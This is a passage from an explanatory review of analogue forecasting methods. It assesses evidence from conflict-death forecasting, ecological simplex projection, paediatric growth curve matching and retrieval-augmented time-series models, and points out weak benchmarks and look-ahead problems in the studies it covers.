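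The comparison with VIEWS covers four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023, with 111 active zones and about 6,300 cells in total. ShapeFinder had a lower squared error in over 62% of the cells, though many of the gains were tiny. For total deaths in a zone, the logarithm of the ratio of VIEWS's error to ShapeFinder's averaged 0.708. If these are natural logarithms, VIEWS's error was typically about twice as large.

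VIEWS had a disadvantage in this test, as Schincariol notes. Its designers tuned it for forecasts up to 36 months ahead, while he tuned ShapeFinder for the six months that the test covered. A version of VIEWS tuned for six months might have done much better.

### Escalations or quiet months?

Averaging the ratios gives every cell or zone the same weight, however many people died there. For the individual cells, Schincariol also reports ratios with 1 added to each error, to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose nobody dies in one cell, where VIEWS forecasts one death and ShapeFinder forecasts none. The logarithm of the ratio is log(2/1) = 0.69 in ShapeFinder's favour. In another cell 500 people die, and VIEWS forecasts 100 while ShapeFinder forecasts 20. VIEWS is closer by 80 deaths, but the logarithm is only log(401/481) = −0.18. The average of the two logarithms therefore favours ShapeFinder,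 although most users would prefer the forecast that was closer in the cell where 500 people died.

This example is invented, but ShapeFinder's actual gains came mainly from places where VIEWS predicted too many deaths. Schincariol divides the deaths in the six months after the forecast by the deaths in the 12 months before it. Steady violence gives a ratio of 0.5, because the earlier period is twice as long. The largest gains were in zones with ratios below 0.5, where violence had subsided and VIEWS forecast far too many deaths. Gains were smaller in zones with ratios up to about 2. Above 3, where the monthly death rate had risen more than sixfold, both systems forecast too few deaths and did about equally badly.

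ShapeFinder's highest forecasts tended to be higher than those of VIEWS, so it didn't get these results simply by forecasting low numbers. Correctly predicting that a conflict will calm down is also useful, since it frees resources for other places. But the test gives no evidence that analogues can warn of a sudden escalation.

The pattern-matching methods can't predict a new war if the recent record contains only zeros. The country-level method then forecasts zero for the next year, which was right for 86% of such records. On the map, an average of about 10% of the deaths in the following six months occurred outside the active zones, where ShapeFinder always forecasts zero. That share was much larger in late 2020, when war broke out in Tigray in northern Ethiopia. VIEWS uses many more variables, but Schincariol finds that no existing model reliably predicts the start of a conflict.

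At the country level, ShapeFinder's gains came instead from following the ups and downs of active wars better than VIEWS did, but this raised its squared error. Its improvements over VIEWS in either test did not come from anticipating rare outbreaks.

### Forecasts made before the event

Only a live forecast removes hindsight completely. The contest that Chadefaux entered included live forecasts, due at the end of September 2020 and covering the following six months. Another VIEWS contest, in 2023, drew 13 teams with 23 models, according to PRIO, and published their forecasts for the next 12 months. Entrants had to submit full probability distributions instead of single numbers, which would suit an analogue method because it already produces a range of continuations.

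ShapeFinder has issued monthly country forecasts for over a year. Schincariol writes that the first report on their performance confirms the model's strong results. This report is more relevant to a user than another retrospective test, but a year is a short time to judge forecasts of rare events, and one large war could change the ranking.

Live forecasts can also rely on data errors that are later corrected. The conflict database behind these forecasts once recorded 30,000 deaths in Ethiopia on a single day, when they had occurred over five months. Its maintainers corrected the entry within a couple of days. A forecast made before the correction would have matched Ethiopia to past cases of a similar spike in other countries, even though deaths in Ethiopia had not spiked that way.

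## Short records from ecological sites and growing children

Epidemics and wars vary so much from one to the next that it is hard to know in advance which past cases belong in the library. The choice is often easier in ecology and paediatrics, where a fisheries survey may count the same species at dozens of sites and a medical database may follow thousands of children on the same treatment. Each record is short, perhaps 20 to 50 yearly counts or seven height measurements, but the records within each collection describe the same kind of system. These collections therefore come closest to a direct test of whether a homogeneous library improves forecasts.

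### Simplex projection

Many ecologists use a form of analogue forecasting called simplex projection, which Sugihara and May introduced in 1990. The forecaster treats the last L values of a series as the coordinates of a point. *Explaining empirical dynamic modelling using verbal, graphical and mathematical approaches* (Edwards, Rogers and Holt, 2024) describes this as turning the series into a path through a space whose axes are its lagged values. The forecaster then finds the nearest points in the library and averages the values that followed them.

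Johnson, Gomez and Munch, in *Leveraging spatial information to forecast nonlinear ecological dynamics*, use predators and prey to explain why one value isn't enough for a forecast. A count of 500 hares could come from the rising or the falling half of a cycle, and next year's count depends on which. Last year's count shows which half it is, even if nobody has counted the predators. Takens' theorem generalises this. In a deterministic system, enough past values of one variable can stand in for the variables nobody measured.

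Kollas, Gewehr and Kioutsioukis (2024), in *Empirical dynamic modelling and enhanced causal analysis of short-length Culex abundance timeseries*, give the formula. If y_i is the value h steps after the i-th analogue, the forecast is

w_1 y_1 + … + w_k y_k, where w_i = exp(−d_i/d̄) / [exp(−d_1/d̄) + … + exp(−d_k/d̄)]

Here d_i is the Euclidean distance from the target to that analogue, and d̄ is the average of the k distances. The method sets k to L + 1, the smallest number of points that can surround another point in L dimensions. In two dimensions, the three points form a triangle, which is a simplex.

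Suppose an index of a fish population was 0.4 last year and 1.0 this year, so L = 2 and k = 3.

| Analogue | Last year, this year | Distance | Weight | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 1.1 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6, 1.0 | 0.2 | 36% | 0.9 |
| C | 0.0, 0.7 | 0.5 | 12% | 1.5 |

The forecast is 0.81, compared with 1.0 for a plain average. The weights depend only on relative distances, so the forecast would be the same if all three analogues were ten times as far away. The forecaster has to check separately whether the matches are close.

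A related method, the S-map, fits a single regression to all library segments, giving closer ones more weight. A parameter θ (theta) sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. When θ = 0, all segments count equally and the S-map is an ordinary linear regression. Comparing forecasts at θ = 0 with forecasts at higher θ on a pooled library therefore shows how much local matching adds to pooling.

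### Joining the records of 23 kinds of fish

Hsieh, Anderson and Sugihara (2008), in *Extending Nonlinear Analysis to Short Ecological Time Series*, joined short series from similar species end to end into one library. They discarded any segment that spanned two species. They called this "dewdrop regression" because each short series adds a few points to the picture, like dewdrops on a cobweb.

One study applied this method to survey data on the larvae of 23 kinds of coastal fish off California. The survey ran from 1951 to 2002 but had a long gap, which left fewer than 40 yearly values per series. The table shows the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, where 1 is perfect.

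| | Each series alone | All 23 pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.045 | 0.543 |
| S-map | 0.099 | 0.603 |

Pooling turned nearly useless forecasts into fairly good ones. Local matching added only 0.06 to the pooled correlation, so most of the gain came from having more data.

The single-series models were weak benchmarks, since the linear one had to estimate five weights from a short record. Hsieh and colleagues also recommend converting each series to yearly changes before joining them. If they did this for the fish, much of the pooled skill could come from a simple pattern. Even if a population's yearly numbers were purely random, a very high year would probably be followed by a lower one, so the changes would be partly predictable. A linear forecast from the last five changes, with the right weights, would have a correlation of about 0.65 with the actual changes. A forecaster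 could match that from one species' record by always predicting a return to its average, but the study didn't include this benchmark.

#### Which species belong together?

Hsieh and colleagues first chose species for the library that live in the same area and presumably interact. They also describe a test based on the data, in which the forecaster predicts each series from every other one and draws a tree with series that predict each other well on neighbouring branches. Series on distant branches probably don't belong in the library.

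Series can pass this test without rising and falling together. In a simulation of five competing species, the populations looked unrelated over time, but a nonlinear model built from one species predicted another with an error of about a quarter of the standard deviation. This is close to the homogeneity an analogue forecast needs.

Hsieh and colleagues also suggest including a series if it improves the forecasts. As with tuning L and k, the final test then needs data that weren't used to choose the series.

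They also tested a library of unlike series by mixing 15 series from a simple linear process with 15 noisy sine waves. The S-map's correlation on this mixture was 0.414, 0.07 higher than the linear version's, because the S-map gave more weight to series of the right kind. Hsieh and colleagues treat this improvement as a false sign of nonlinearity, but it helps a forecaster because local matching partly sorts the library by itself. No method could help when the library contained only the wrong kind of series. Using one kind to forecast the other gave a correlation of −0.094.

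Adding open-ocean species to the coastal fish lowered the correlation from 0.666 to 0.587 in a version of the test that kept similar series together. Hsieh and colleagues cite this as evidence against mixing the two groups. However, the mean absolute error hardly changed (0.582 and 0.581), and the test with both groups seems to have included forecasts for the open-ocean species, which may be harder to predict.

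The fish results come from cross-validation, in which the forecaster hides some of the data and predicts it from the rest. These tests broke the look-ahead rule because the library included other species' records from the years being predicted.

### Sharing between sites

Ecologists often have records of one species from many sites. Johnson and colleagues tested when combining sites improves forecasts. They used a Gaussian process, a flexible regression in which library segments that more closely resemble the target have more influence on the forecast, and fitted it to each site separately and to ten sites together.

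They began with three simulated ecosystems in which every site followed the same rules. With 25 observations per site, combining the sites cut the error by about half. With 75, separate and combined data gave about equally accurate forecasts. The gain was also larger for complicated dynamics, at about 65% for chaotic populations that were out of step with each other and 20% for populations with regular cycles. A regular cycle is easy to learn from a short record, so data from other sites helps less.

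The next simulations varied the population's growth rate between sites. As the differences grew, the combined forecasts got steadily worse and eventually became less accurate than the separate ones, which hardly changed in accuracy. The simulations support both claims about when the method helps, and the comparison is fair because it includes a within-series version of the same model.

#### Squid, hake and butterfish

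The gains were smaller on real data. Johnson and colleagues forecast squid, silver hake and butterfish from 36 years of trawl surveys off the north-eastern United States. They used only earlier years to make each forecast and measured the errors over the last ten years. Combining data from four large regions lowered the error by about 12% on average. When they divided the coast into small survey areas and combined data only from areas within the same region, the error fell by about 20%.

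Johnson and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the small areas being more alike. Their measure of differences in average abundance supports this. For squid, for example, it fell from 1.54 for the regions to 1.10 for the small areas. But forecasts from single small areas were also less accurate than those from single regions. Pooling helps more when the target's own record is noisy, as in the simple model of product averages, so the gain might have grown even if the small areas were no more alike than the regions.

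Sites can also be too similar. If ten sites rise and fall together, they provide little more information than one. The guide to GPEDM, a software package for these methods, recommends combining populations that follow similar rules but aren't strongly synchronised.

#### Mosquitoes at seven stations

Kollas and colleagues had even shorter records, which gave the highest mosquito count of each year from 2011 to 2020 at seven stations near Thessaloniki, Greece. Ten counts give nine yearly changes, so with L = 3 each station has only six segments with a known next value, or 42 in all.

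Simplex projection and the S-map both predicted that the peak would fall at every station in 2021, and it did at six of the seven. The S-map's average error was 420 mosquitoes and simplex projection's was 904, but these averages exclude the station where the predicted direction was wrong. The study also did not compare the two methods with a simple one, such as a forecast of no change.

Predicting the direction correctly at all six stations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the stations are close enough to share much of their weather. Although they are far enough apart that few mosquitoes fly between them, a single summer with poor conditions for mosquitoes could explain all six falls.

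### Eight copies of one community

Fujita, Ushio and colleagues (2023), in *Alternative stable states, nonlinear behavior, and predictability of microbiome dynamics*, used series that were about as alike as an experiment can make them. They grew bacteria from soil or pond water in one of three nutrient media, with eight copies of each combination of source and medium, and kept all 48 communities at the same temperature. Every day for 110 days, they replaced a fifth of each culture with fresh medium and used DNA to measure how common each type of bacterium was.

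They then forecast each community from the other seven copies, up to seven days ahead. For many bacteria, the predictions tracked the actual numbers, though less closely further ahead. Accuracy improved as the library grew from one copy to seven. It also varied with the medium, the source of the bacteria, the diversity of the community and how much the target differed from the other copies.

In three of the six combinations, abrupt changes replaced more than half of a community's composition. The timing and the result differed between copies. Forecast errors were high just after these shifts, and Fujita and colleagues conclude that predicting the exact course of such shifts seems inherently difficult. A shared origin, diet and temperature therefore didn't ensure similar continuations. Seven copies may also be too few to show every path a community can take.

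The other copies were more useful for warning that a shift was coming. Fujita and colleagues used them to estimate which compositions are stable, then simulated random changes from the target's current composition. If the simulations ended in many different stable states, they treated the community as unstable. They tested this measure by how often it ranked a day before an abrupt shift as less stable than an ordinary day, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Seven days ahead, it did so 73% to 96% of the time in the combinations with enough shifts to test. A lab could act on such a warning without knowing what the community would turn into.

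Live forecasts would probably be less accurate than these, because all the copies started together and Fujita and colleagues matched each one against the others' full 110 days. On day 82, someone accidentally added a richer medium to all the communities grown on the poorest medium. This seems to have had little effect on their composition, but the total amount of bacterial DNA rose late in the experiment. A forecast made on day 80 could draw on what the other copies did after the accident.

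They also scaled each target using its whole record and chose θ by the error on the target itself. They calculated a forecast of no change, the obvious benchmark for daily data, but they mostly discuss the difference between linear and nonlinear matching.

### Curve matching for children's growth

Doctors plot a child's height on a chart. In *Curve Matching*, van Buuren (2014) proposed adding the curves of a few older children who had grown similarly up to the same age, so that the doctor and parents could see how those children grew afterward.

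Instead of comparing the past measurements directly, van Buuren's demonstration matches children on a prediction. Suppose the child is three months old and the doctor wants to know her length at 14 months. The procedure is as follows:

1. Use a database of 1,933 children to fit a regression that predicts length at 14 months from the measurements at birth and at one, two and three months. The regression also uses facts such as sex, birth weight and the parents' heights.
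2. Calculate the predicted length for the child and for everyone in the database.
3. Find the five children whose predicted lengths are closest to hers and plot their actual curves.

This technique is called predictive mean matching. Close matches become rare when many features have to match, so a regression combines the features into one number, the predicted length. Features that don't affect later growth get little weight. But two children can have the same predicted length for different reasons, so the matched curves may not look much like the child's own.

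Five or ten curves are enough for a readable chart, but van Buuren recommends at least 50 for estimating a prediction interval.

Even a large database may have few matches for the children doctors worry about most, since very small and very large children are rare. In an example with a simpler matching rule, van Buuren matched a boy born at 32 weeks of pregnancy against 121 children born equally early, and one of the five matches for head size was clearly poor. The same few children may also be matched repeatedly to unusual cases, so van Buuren recommends adding clinical patients to the database. As of 2014, nobody had tested whether curve matching improved children's health.

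### Children receiving growth hormone

van Dommelen, Arnaud and Koledova (2022), in *Curve matching to predict growth in patients receiving growth hormone therapy*, tested the idea on children who were short because they lacked growth hormone or had been born small. They measured height as a standard deviation score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the child's age and sex.

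The matching database held monthly scores for 3,213 children over four years of treatment. For each new patient, the method found the 25 children whose scores had been closest to the patient's so far and averaged their later scores. It gave more weight to children with common growth curves, which pulls the forecast towards typical growth.

The table shows the standard deviation of the forecast errors, by how much of the child's history was known.

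| Known height scores | Children tested | 12 months after start | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of treatment only | 1,356 | 0.3 | | |
| Start and months 1–3 | 689 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Start and months 4–6 | 843 | | 0.3 | |
| Start and months 9–12 | 853 | | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Start, months 7–12 and months 13–24 | 630 | | | 0.3 |

An error of 0.2 is about 1.1 cm for a seven-year-old and 1.5 cm for a 15-year-old. More history clearly improved the forecasts, so very short records limited curve matching too. The table doesn't show whether curve matching has its largest advantage for short records, because van Dommelen and colleagues didn't run a within-series model on the same children. They say their errors are comparable to those reported for more complex models. But height changes slowly, so adding the average gain to the child's latest score might have worked nearly as well.

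The standard deviation also does not measure consistent bias. After two years of treatment, the forecasts were too low on average for children who had started at 11 or older. Van Dommelen and colleagues suggest matching on puberty as well.

Restricting the matches to children with the same diagnosis left the errors about the same or slightly higher, probably because the two groups grew similarly and there were fewer children to choose from. A diagnosis is a useful filter only if it separates children who will grow differently. Van Dommelen and colleagues excluded children with Turner syndrome, a genetic condition, because those children generally catch up less.

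#### A filter that uses the future

The test also left out some of the hardest cases, because Van Dommelen and colleagues kept only children whose growth curves showed a yearly increase in height score during the four years. This removed 359 of the 3,685 children (about 10%) from the matching database, and they applied the same criteria to the children they tested. A doctor can't apply this filter at the start of treatment, because it depends on how the child responds. The errors would probably be larger in a clinic, and the matched curves would make treatment look more reliable than it is.

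#### Showing the curves to doctors and families

Van Dommelen and colleagues argue that doctors will trust matched curves more readily than a complicated model. Doctors already compare patients with others they remember, and the database gives them more patients to compare. The curves also show uncertainty in a way families can understand. The forecast is probably reliable if the 25 matched children grew alike and unreliable if their curves spread out.

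This is a good argument for showing the individual curves alongside the average, but their spread can mislead. In one example from van Dommelen and colleagues, a child's score hardly moved for six months, so the matches were mostly children with little catch-up growth. The child then grew much faster than predicted. A new search after the 12-month visit would have found better matches, but too late for a decision made at six months. Van Dommelen and colleagues didn't report how often outcomes fell within the range of the matched curves.

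The curves also include estimates that look like measurements. Children in the test data had about seven measurements each, taken at irregular times, and a statistical model filled in the monthly scores used for matching. A doctor should be able to see which parts of a curve were measured and which were estimated.

The pharmaceutical company Merck funded the study and provided the data, which came partly from a system connected to its growth hormone injection device. One author worked for Merck and owned shares in it, and another worked for an affiliate. Van Dommelen, who did the analysis at the Dutch research organisation TNO, had a consultancy agreement with the company. The authors recommend further validation on other data, which would be most informative if independent researchers did it and included the children who didn't respond to treatment.

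## Experiments with trained models

The buyer could train a global model on the 300 product histories instead of searching them for analogues. If the trained model already captures the information in the closest matches, searching for them won't improve the forecast. Researchers have tested this by adding analogues to trained models and measuring how much the errors fall. However, most of their target series had hundreds of past observations, so the results apply only indirectly to a product like the kettle.

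### How a trained model stores other series

Suppose the buyer trains a global model to forecast next month's sales from the previous four months. Each product has 60 months of sales and supplies 56 training examples, for a total of 16,800. A very simple version has one parameter, w, and predicts that sales will change by w times the latest monthly change. Training picks the w with the lowest average error over the 16,800 examples. Kettle sales rose by 10 to 140 in October, so if w is 0.6, the model forecasts 146 for November. The buyer could now delete the histories, since the model keeps only the 0.6 from them.

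That number may be a compromise. If half the products tend to repeat last month's change in full and the other half repeat only a fifth of it, the right forecast is 150 for the first group and 142 for the second. A neural network has thousands or millions of parameters, so it can learn to distinguish the two groups by their earlier months. This works only if the input includes enough of those months to tell the groups apart, as in Montero-Manso and Hyndman's result.

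Training also favours common patterns. If 20 of the 16,800 examples end in a sudden collapse, they make up about 0.1% of the data, and errors on them add little to the training loss. An analogue search with k = 20 could find all of them, so explicit analogues should help most with rare patterns.

### Competition winners and clustering

Global models drew wide attention after the M4 competition. Smyl's winning entry gave each series its own exponential smoothing parameters but trained a neural network across many series. Its error was nearly 10% lower than that of the organisers' main benchmark, an average of exponential smoothing methods. In the M5 competition of 2020, entrants forecast daily sales of Walmart products. The winner averaged several global models built from decision trees and beat the best benchmark by about 22%. The M5 data also included prices and calendar events, so training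 across series doesn't account for the whole gain.

Semenoglou and colleagues (2021) made a more direct comparison on M4's monthly series. They found that neural networks trained across series could be more accurate than models fitted to one series at a time, if the researchers set up the training well. But even the shortest series had 42 observations, so this is weak evidence about a target series with eight.

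Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl (2020) clustered series by features such as the strength of their trend and seasonality, then trained a separate network on each cluster. On data from two competitions, this gave lower average errors than one network trained on all the series. In the example above, clustering would let the buyer fit a w of 1 for one cluster and 0.2 for the other.

Clustering has the same drawbacks as narrowing an analogue library. The kettle's record is also too short to show how seasonal its sales are, so its category or price would probably be a better guide to which group it belongs in.

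### Adding a search to a trained model

A retrieval-augmented forecaster keeps the library after training and consults it for every forecast. *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes one called RAFT, which works as follows:

1. Cut the known history into overlapping segments, each with L values to match and the h values that followed.
2. Subtract the last matched value from each segment and its continuation, and do the same for the target.
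3. Find the k segments that correlate most highly with the target.
4. Average their continuations, weighting each by exp(correlation/0.1).
5. Give this average and the target's recent values to a linear model that has learned to combine them.
6. Add the target's last value back.

Suppose the three best matches have correlations of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, which give them weights of 55%, 33% and 12%. If their sales one month later were up 10 units, up 6 and down 4, the weighted average is a rise of 7 units. A plain analogue forecast would add 7 to the target's last value. RAFT instead uses a linear model that has learned how much weight to give this average and how much to give the target's own recent movements. RAFT also repeats the search on averages of two and four time steps, which helps it match slower patterns.

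*TS-RAG* (Ning, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adds a search to a time-series foundation model, a large model pretrained on many kinds of series. The main tests use Chronos-Bolt as the foundation model. An encoder converts the target's last 512 observations into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the pattern, and the search finds the ten library segments with the closest embeddings. Added layers compare the continuation of each segment with the foundation model's internal summary of the target, weight the continuations, and add the result to that summary. The foundation model's last layer turns the sum into a forecast for the next 64 steps. Training changes only the added layers.

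### Whose past is in the library?

RAFT and most of its successors search the target's own past. Their developers usually test them on long records of electricity use, traffic, weather and exchange rates, with inputs of up to 720 observations. A segment of 720 matched values and the 96 that follow takes up 816 observations, which is 34 days of hourly data but 68 years of monthly sales. Even the shorter inputs are long compared with the kettle's series. *TS-RAG* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a different method from Ning's of the same name, uses inputs of 96 observations.

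Ning and colleagues are an exception because they compared several libraries. They forecast the four ETT datasets, which contain hourly or 15-minute measurements from two electricity transformers. The table shows how each library changed Chronos-Bolt's error, with negative numbers for improvements. The first four columns of figures give changes in mean squared error, and the last gives the change in absolute error averaged over the four datasets.

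| Source of the library | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different field | −0.4% | −2.0% | −2.0% | +0.6% | +1.0% |
| A closely related dataset | −0.8% | −2.5% | −3.7% | +1.0% | +0.2% |
| Many fields | −1.4% | −3.4% | −4.4% | +1.7% | −0.2% |
| Earlier data from the same dataset | −1.6% | −2.6% | −6.5% | −1.4% | −0.9% |

Using other series reduced squared error a little and absolute error hardly at all. On ETTm2, every library from elsewhere made the forecasts worse. Ning and colleagues' main result, an average reduction in squared error of about 3.4% over seven datasets, comes from the last kind of library, which a new product doesn't have.

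The "many fields" library is a sample of the data used to pretrain Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-Bolt, so Chronos-Bolt had probably trained on much of it. Searching the library still lowered the squared error by 2.3% on average, which suggests that the model's parameters hadn't captured everything useful in it. But Ning and colleagues trained their added layers on 26 million examples, which may account for part of the gain. They don't report results for a version that received random segments, which would separate the effect of retrieval from that of the extra training.

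The table only modestly supports the claim about homogeneous libraries. The related dataset was more useful than one from a different field on three of the four targets, but the mixed library was better still on the same three. The mixed library was also much larger, with 2.8 million segments, while a related transformer dataset could supply at most about 240,000, even with heavy overlap.

Ning and colleagues also tried matching on fewer observations. With a library from the same dataset, using only the last 64 observations for the search reduced the average gain from 3.4% to 1.2%. The gain was 2.2% with 128 observations but 0.6% with 256, so it didn't grow steadily with length. The foundation model still received all 512 observations in every case, so these results don't show how well the method works when the whole history is short.

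### Do the matches matter?

*Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (Zhou, Schöner and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing test with random segments. Its method, SARAF, averages a linear model's forecast with the continuations of matched segments, then passes the result through a final linear layer. The table shows mean squared errors on standardised data, averaged over four horizons from 96 to 720 steps.

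| Dataset | Model without analogues | Model with random segments | Model with matched segments | Matched segments alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.415 | 1.328 |
| ETTm1 | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.346 | 1.272 |
| Exchange rates | 0.411 | 0.402 | 0.394 | 0.377 |
| Electricity use | 0.163 | 0.164 | 0.152 | 1.613 |
| Road traffic | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.395 | 2.768 |

Matched segments lowered the error by 1% to 7%. Random segments didn't lower it except on exchange rates, where they gave about half the gain of matched segments. On the other four datasets, the improvement therefore came from finding similar patterns rather than from the added components.

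The errors in the last column are suspiciously large, because always forecasting the long-run average would typically score around 1 on standardised data. SARAF matches series by correlation, which ignores their level. If it then averages continuations at the wrong level, it has the same problem that ruined one of Arslan and colleagues' traffic forecasts. The column is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a well-built analogue forecast would be.

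On exchange rates, the analogues did better alone than with the model. Averaging many continuations tends to produce a flat forecast, so this may show only that a flat forecast is hard to beat for currencies. None of the nine methods that Zhou and colleagues compared with SARAF forecasts by repeating the last value.

To test how RAFT handles rare patterns, its developers inserted a distinctive pattern into synthetic training data once, twice or four times, then measured the error when it appeared again. If the pattern followed a regular statistical rule, the search lowered the squared error by 14.7% after one earlier appearance and by 9.2% after four. If the pattern was a random walk, the reductions were 31.5% and 16.0%. The search therefore helped most when the pattern was rare in the training data and followed no simple rule.

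For regular patterns, a better model could replace the search. TimesNet, a neural network that uses no search, was more accurate than RAFT when such a pattern had appeared two or four times. RAFT was more accurate when the pattern had appeared only once, and on all the random walks. A retailer with a good global model might therefore use the search mainly for products whose recent sales look unusual.

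Some models can't make use of analogues. *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title as RAFT's, describes a method called RAF that adds retrieved examples to the start of the target's history and gives the longer series to a forecasting model. RAF helped a larger version of Chronos more than a small one. Average gains were negligible or negative for a simple linear model, a decision-tree model and ARIMA. ARIMA would treat the retrieved examples as part of the target's own history.

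The benefit can also disappear when the underlying model improves. In Ning and colleagues' tests, RAF lowered average squared error by 2.6% with the original Chronos but raised it by 1.8% with the more accurate Chronos-Bolt. RAF competes with their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Correcting a foundation model's forecast

*ECHO* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that makes two corrections. The method needs only the foundation model's inputs and forecasts, so it also works with models whose internal workings the user can't see.

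For the first, ECHO finds 20 earlier segments of the same series and averages what followed them, using learned weights. It then moves the model's forecast part of the way towards that average. If the model forecasts 150, the average is 158 and ECHO sets the correction strength at 0.25, the corrected forecast is 152. The strength can't exceed 0.5, and it depends on factors such as how close the matches are and how much their continuations differ.

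For the second correction, ECHO learns from the foundation model's past errors on the series. If the model has repeatedly forecast too low after sharp falls, ECHO raises its forecast in similar situations. It then averages the two corrected forecasts, giving more weight to the one that has been more accurate. The corrections and their weights use only outcomes known by the forecast date, so ECHO satisfies the look-ahead rule.

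Zhang, Dai and colleagues tested ECHO with five foundation models on nine datasets. It lowered the squared error in all 45 combinations.

| Foundation model | Average error alone | Average error with ECHO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundial | 0.181 | 0.170 | −5.6% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.184 | 0.172 | −6.6% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.192 | 0.172 | −10.4% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.200 | 0.181 | −9.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.240 | 0.206 | −14.4% |

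The less accurate models generally gained more. About two-thirds of Chronos-Bolt's improvement came from two datasets, on solar power and traffic, where it had done badly. Four of the nine datasets come from the same two electrical transformers, so the nine provide less independent evidence than nine unrelated datasets would.

Analogues account for only part of these gains. With TimesFM 2.5, the analogue correction alone lowered the error by 3% to 5% on transformers, exchange rates and weather. The error correction alone lowered the error on weather by about 10% but raised it on exchange rates by almost a fifth. Combining the two corrections avoided that increase and kept most of the gain on weather.

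ECHO takes all its analogues from the target's own past, and a single segment takes up 576 observations. However, it does use other series to learn how to weight the analogues and how much to rely on them. Zhang, Dai and colleagues trained the component that does this on 50,000 examples from many fields, which worked better on every dataset they evaluated than training it only on the target dataset. A forecaster with a short target series might be able to combine this training with analogues from other series, but the experiments don't test that combination.

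### Alike pasts with unlike futures

Zhou and colleagues measured how reliably similar pasts were followed by similar futures in electricity-use and exchange-rate data. For each test segment, they found the ten most similar past segments and checked whether the closest matches also had the most similar continuations. On electricity use, the average rank correlation was 1, which means perfect agreement. On exchange rates, it was only 0.285, and some continuations had almost nothing in common with the actual outcome.

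They attribute the difference to stationarity, meaning that the statistical behaviour of a series stays the same over time. By a standard test, 97.2% of the electricity series were stationary, compared with 12.5% of the exchange rates. Two datasets can't establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible because people use electricity in similar ways every Monday, while a currency's past rises are little help in predicting its next one.

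To address this problem, SARAF gives priority to segments from the same hour, weekday or month as the target. On less stationary data, it also selects a more varied set of analogues and weights them more evenly. The calendar rule helped more consistently. Removing it raised the error on all five datasets tested, by 0.3% to 2.6%. Removing the variety rule raised the error on exchange rates by 1.5% but slightly lowered it on electricity use.

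*Spectral Retrieval-Augmented Time-Series Forecasting* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares segments by their mix of fast and slow cycles. Correlation may rank segments with six and twelve cycles about equally against a target with ten cycles over the same period, although twelve is much closer. The method divides each segment into overlapping frames, compares the strength and timing of the cycles in each frame, and gives recent frames more weight. Its error was 2.0% lower than RAFT's on average, and it did better on seven of eight datasets, with exchange rates again the exception.

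Adding a few broad features can also improve the search. The method in *Semantics-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* writes a short description of each segment's dates, season, trend and volatility, and looks for similar descriptions as well as similar numbers. Its average squared error was 2.6% lower than RAFT's. This fits the earlier theoretical point that a few stable summaries are easier to match than every fluctuation.

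Better matching can't remove all uncertainty about what comes next. *Beyond Extrapolation* (Chong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that averaging several continuations can hide this uncertainty by blurring distinct futures, which is also why ShapeFinder sorts continuations into scenarios. Chong, Zhou and colleagues instead give the model a hint, which is what happened after the forecast period in similar past cases. Each library segment then has to cover the matched period, the forecast period and a later stretch as long as the matched period. With 96 observations in each, a segment needs 288, so this approach is even less suited to short records.

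*Decouple to Reuse* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TimeFKA, a method that searches for trends and seasonal patterns separately, because a segment may match the target in only one of them. It draws both from the varied series used to pretrain Chronos. The buyer could use the same idea to combine the growth of earlier kettles with the Christmas peak of toasters. TimeFKA stores typical trends and seasonal patterns from the matched periods and uses them to enrich a foundation model's summary of the target, rather than copying what came after those periods.

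### Copying from a long history

A simple search can beat a foundation model if the target series is long enough. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, take the last few observations, find the closest earlier stretch of the same series, and use what followed it as the forecast. This is a within-series analogue forecast with k = 1.

In tests on 135 simulated chaotic systems, which follow fixed rules but magnify small differences over time, copying was more accurate with 512 past observations than all six foundation models tested, including Chronos, TimesFM 2.0 and Moirai 2.0. Copying also did well on real measurements. For a set of coupled electronic circuits, its average absolute error was 0.083 over the first 50 steps, compared with 0.111 for Chronos, the next best.

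A single match (k = 1) works here because the simulated systems contain no noise. The competition series do contain noise, and k = 1 was the worst setting for them.

Copying improves with a longer history because closer matches become available. The improvement is slower for systems with more dimensions, as the earlier theory predicts. The version of Chronos that Zhang and Gilpin tested accepted only the last 512 observations as input, so it couldn't benefit from a longer record.

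On short histories, the result reversed and Chronos beat copying. A short history has few earlier stretches to copy from. For the kettle, if the buyer matches on the last four months and avoids overlap, the only earlier stretch is March to June. The forecast for November to January then repeats the July to September sales of 125, 140 and 130. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that Chronos does better on short histories partly because it can continue a local trend. It learned to do this from other series during pretraining.

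So the success of copying is no evidence for cross-series analogues, which are meant for targets without a long past. Chronos's advantage on short histories supports the wider idea that other series can make up for missing data. But Chronos learned from other series through training, and Zhang and Gilpin didn't test a search through the other systems' histories.

### Foundation models on short histories

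The buyer would most like to know how well a current foundation model forecasts from eight months of sales, and whether data from related products improves the forecast. The benchmarks used for RAFT, SARAF and ECHO don't test this because their inputs are far too long.

Chronos-2, released in 2025, is the most relevant model because it can take several related series as input together. Some of its layers compare different times within one series, and others compare different series at the same time. The buyer could give it the kettle's eight months along with the full records of 20 kitchen appliances, without retraining it. Ansari and colleagues reported that forecasting series together helped most when individual histories were short. This finding supports the claim about short targets, although they compared joint forecasts with separate forecasts from the same model, not with an analogue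 search. ECHO improved Chronos-2 by 9.4%, but its analogues came from long records of the target itself, so that result isn't evidence about short targets.

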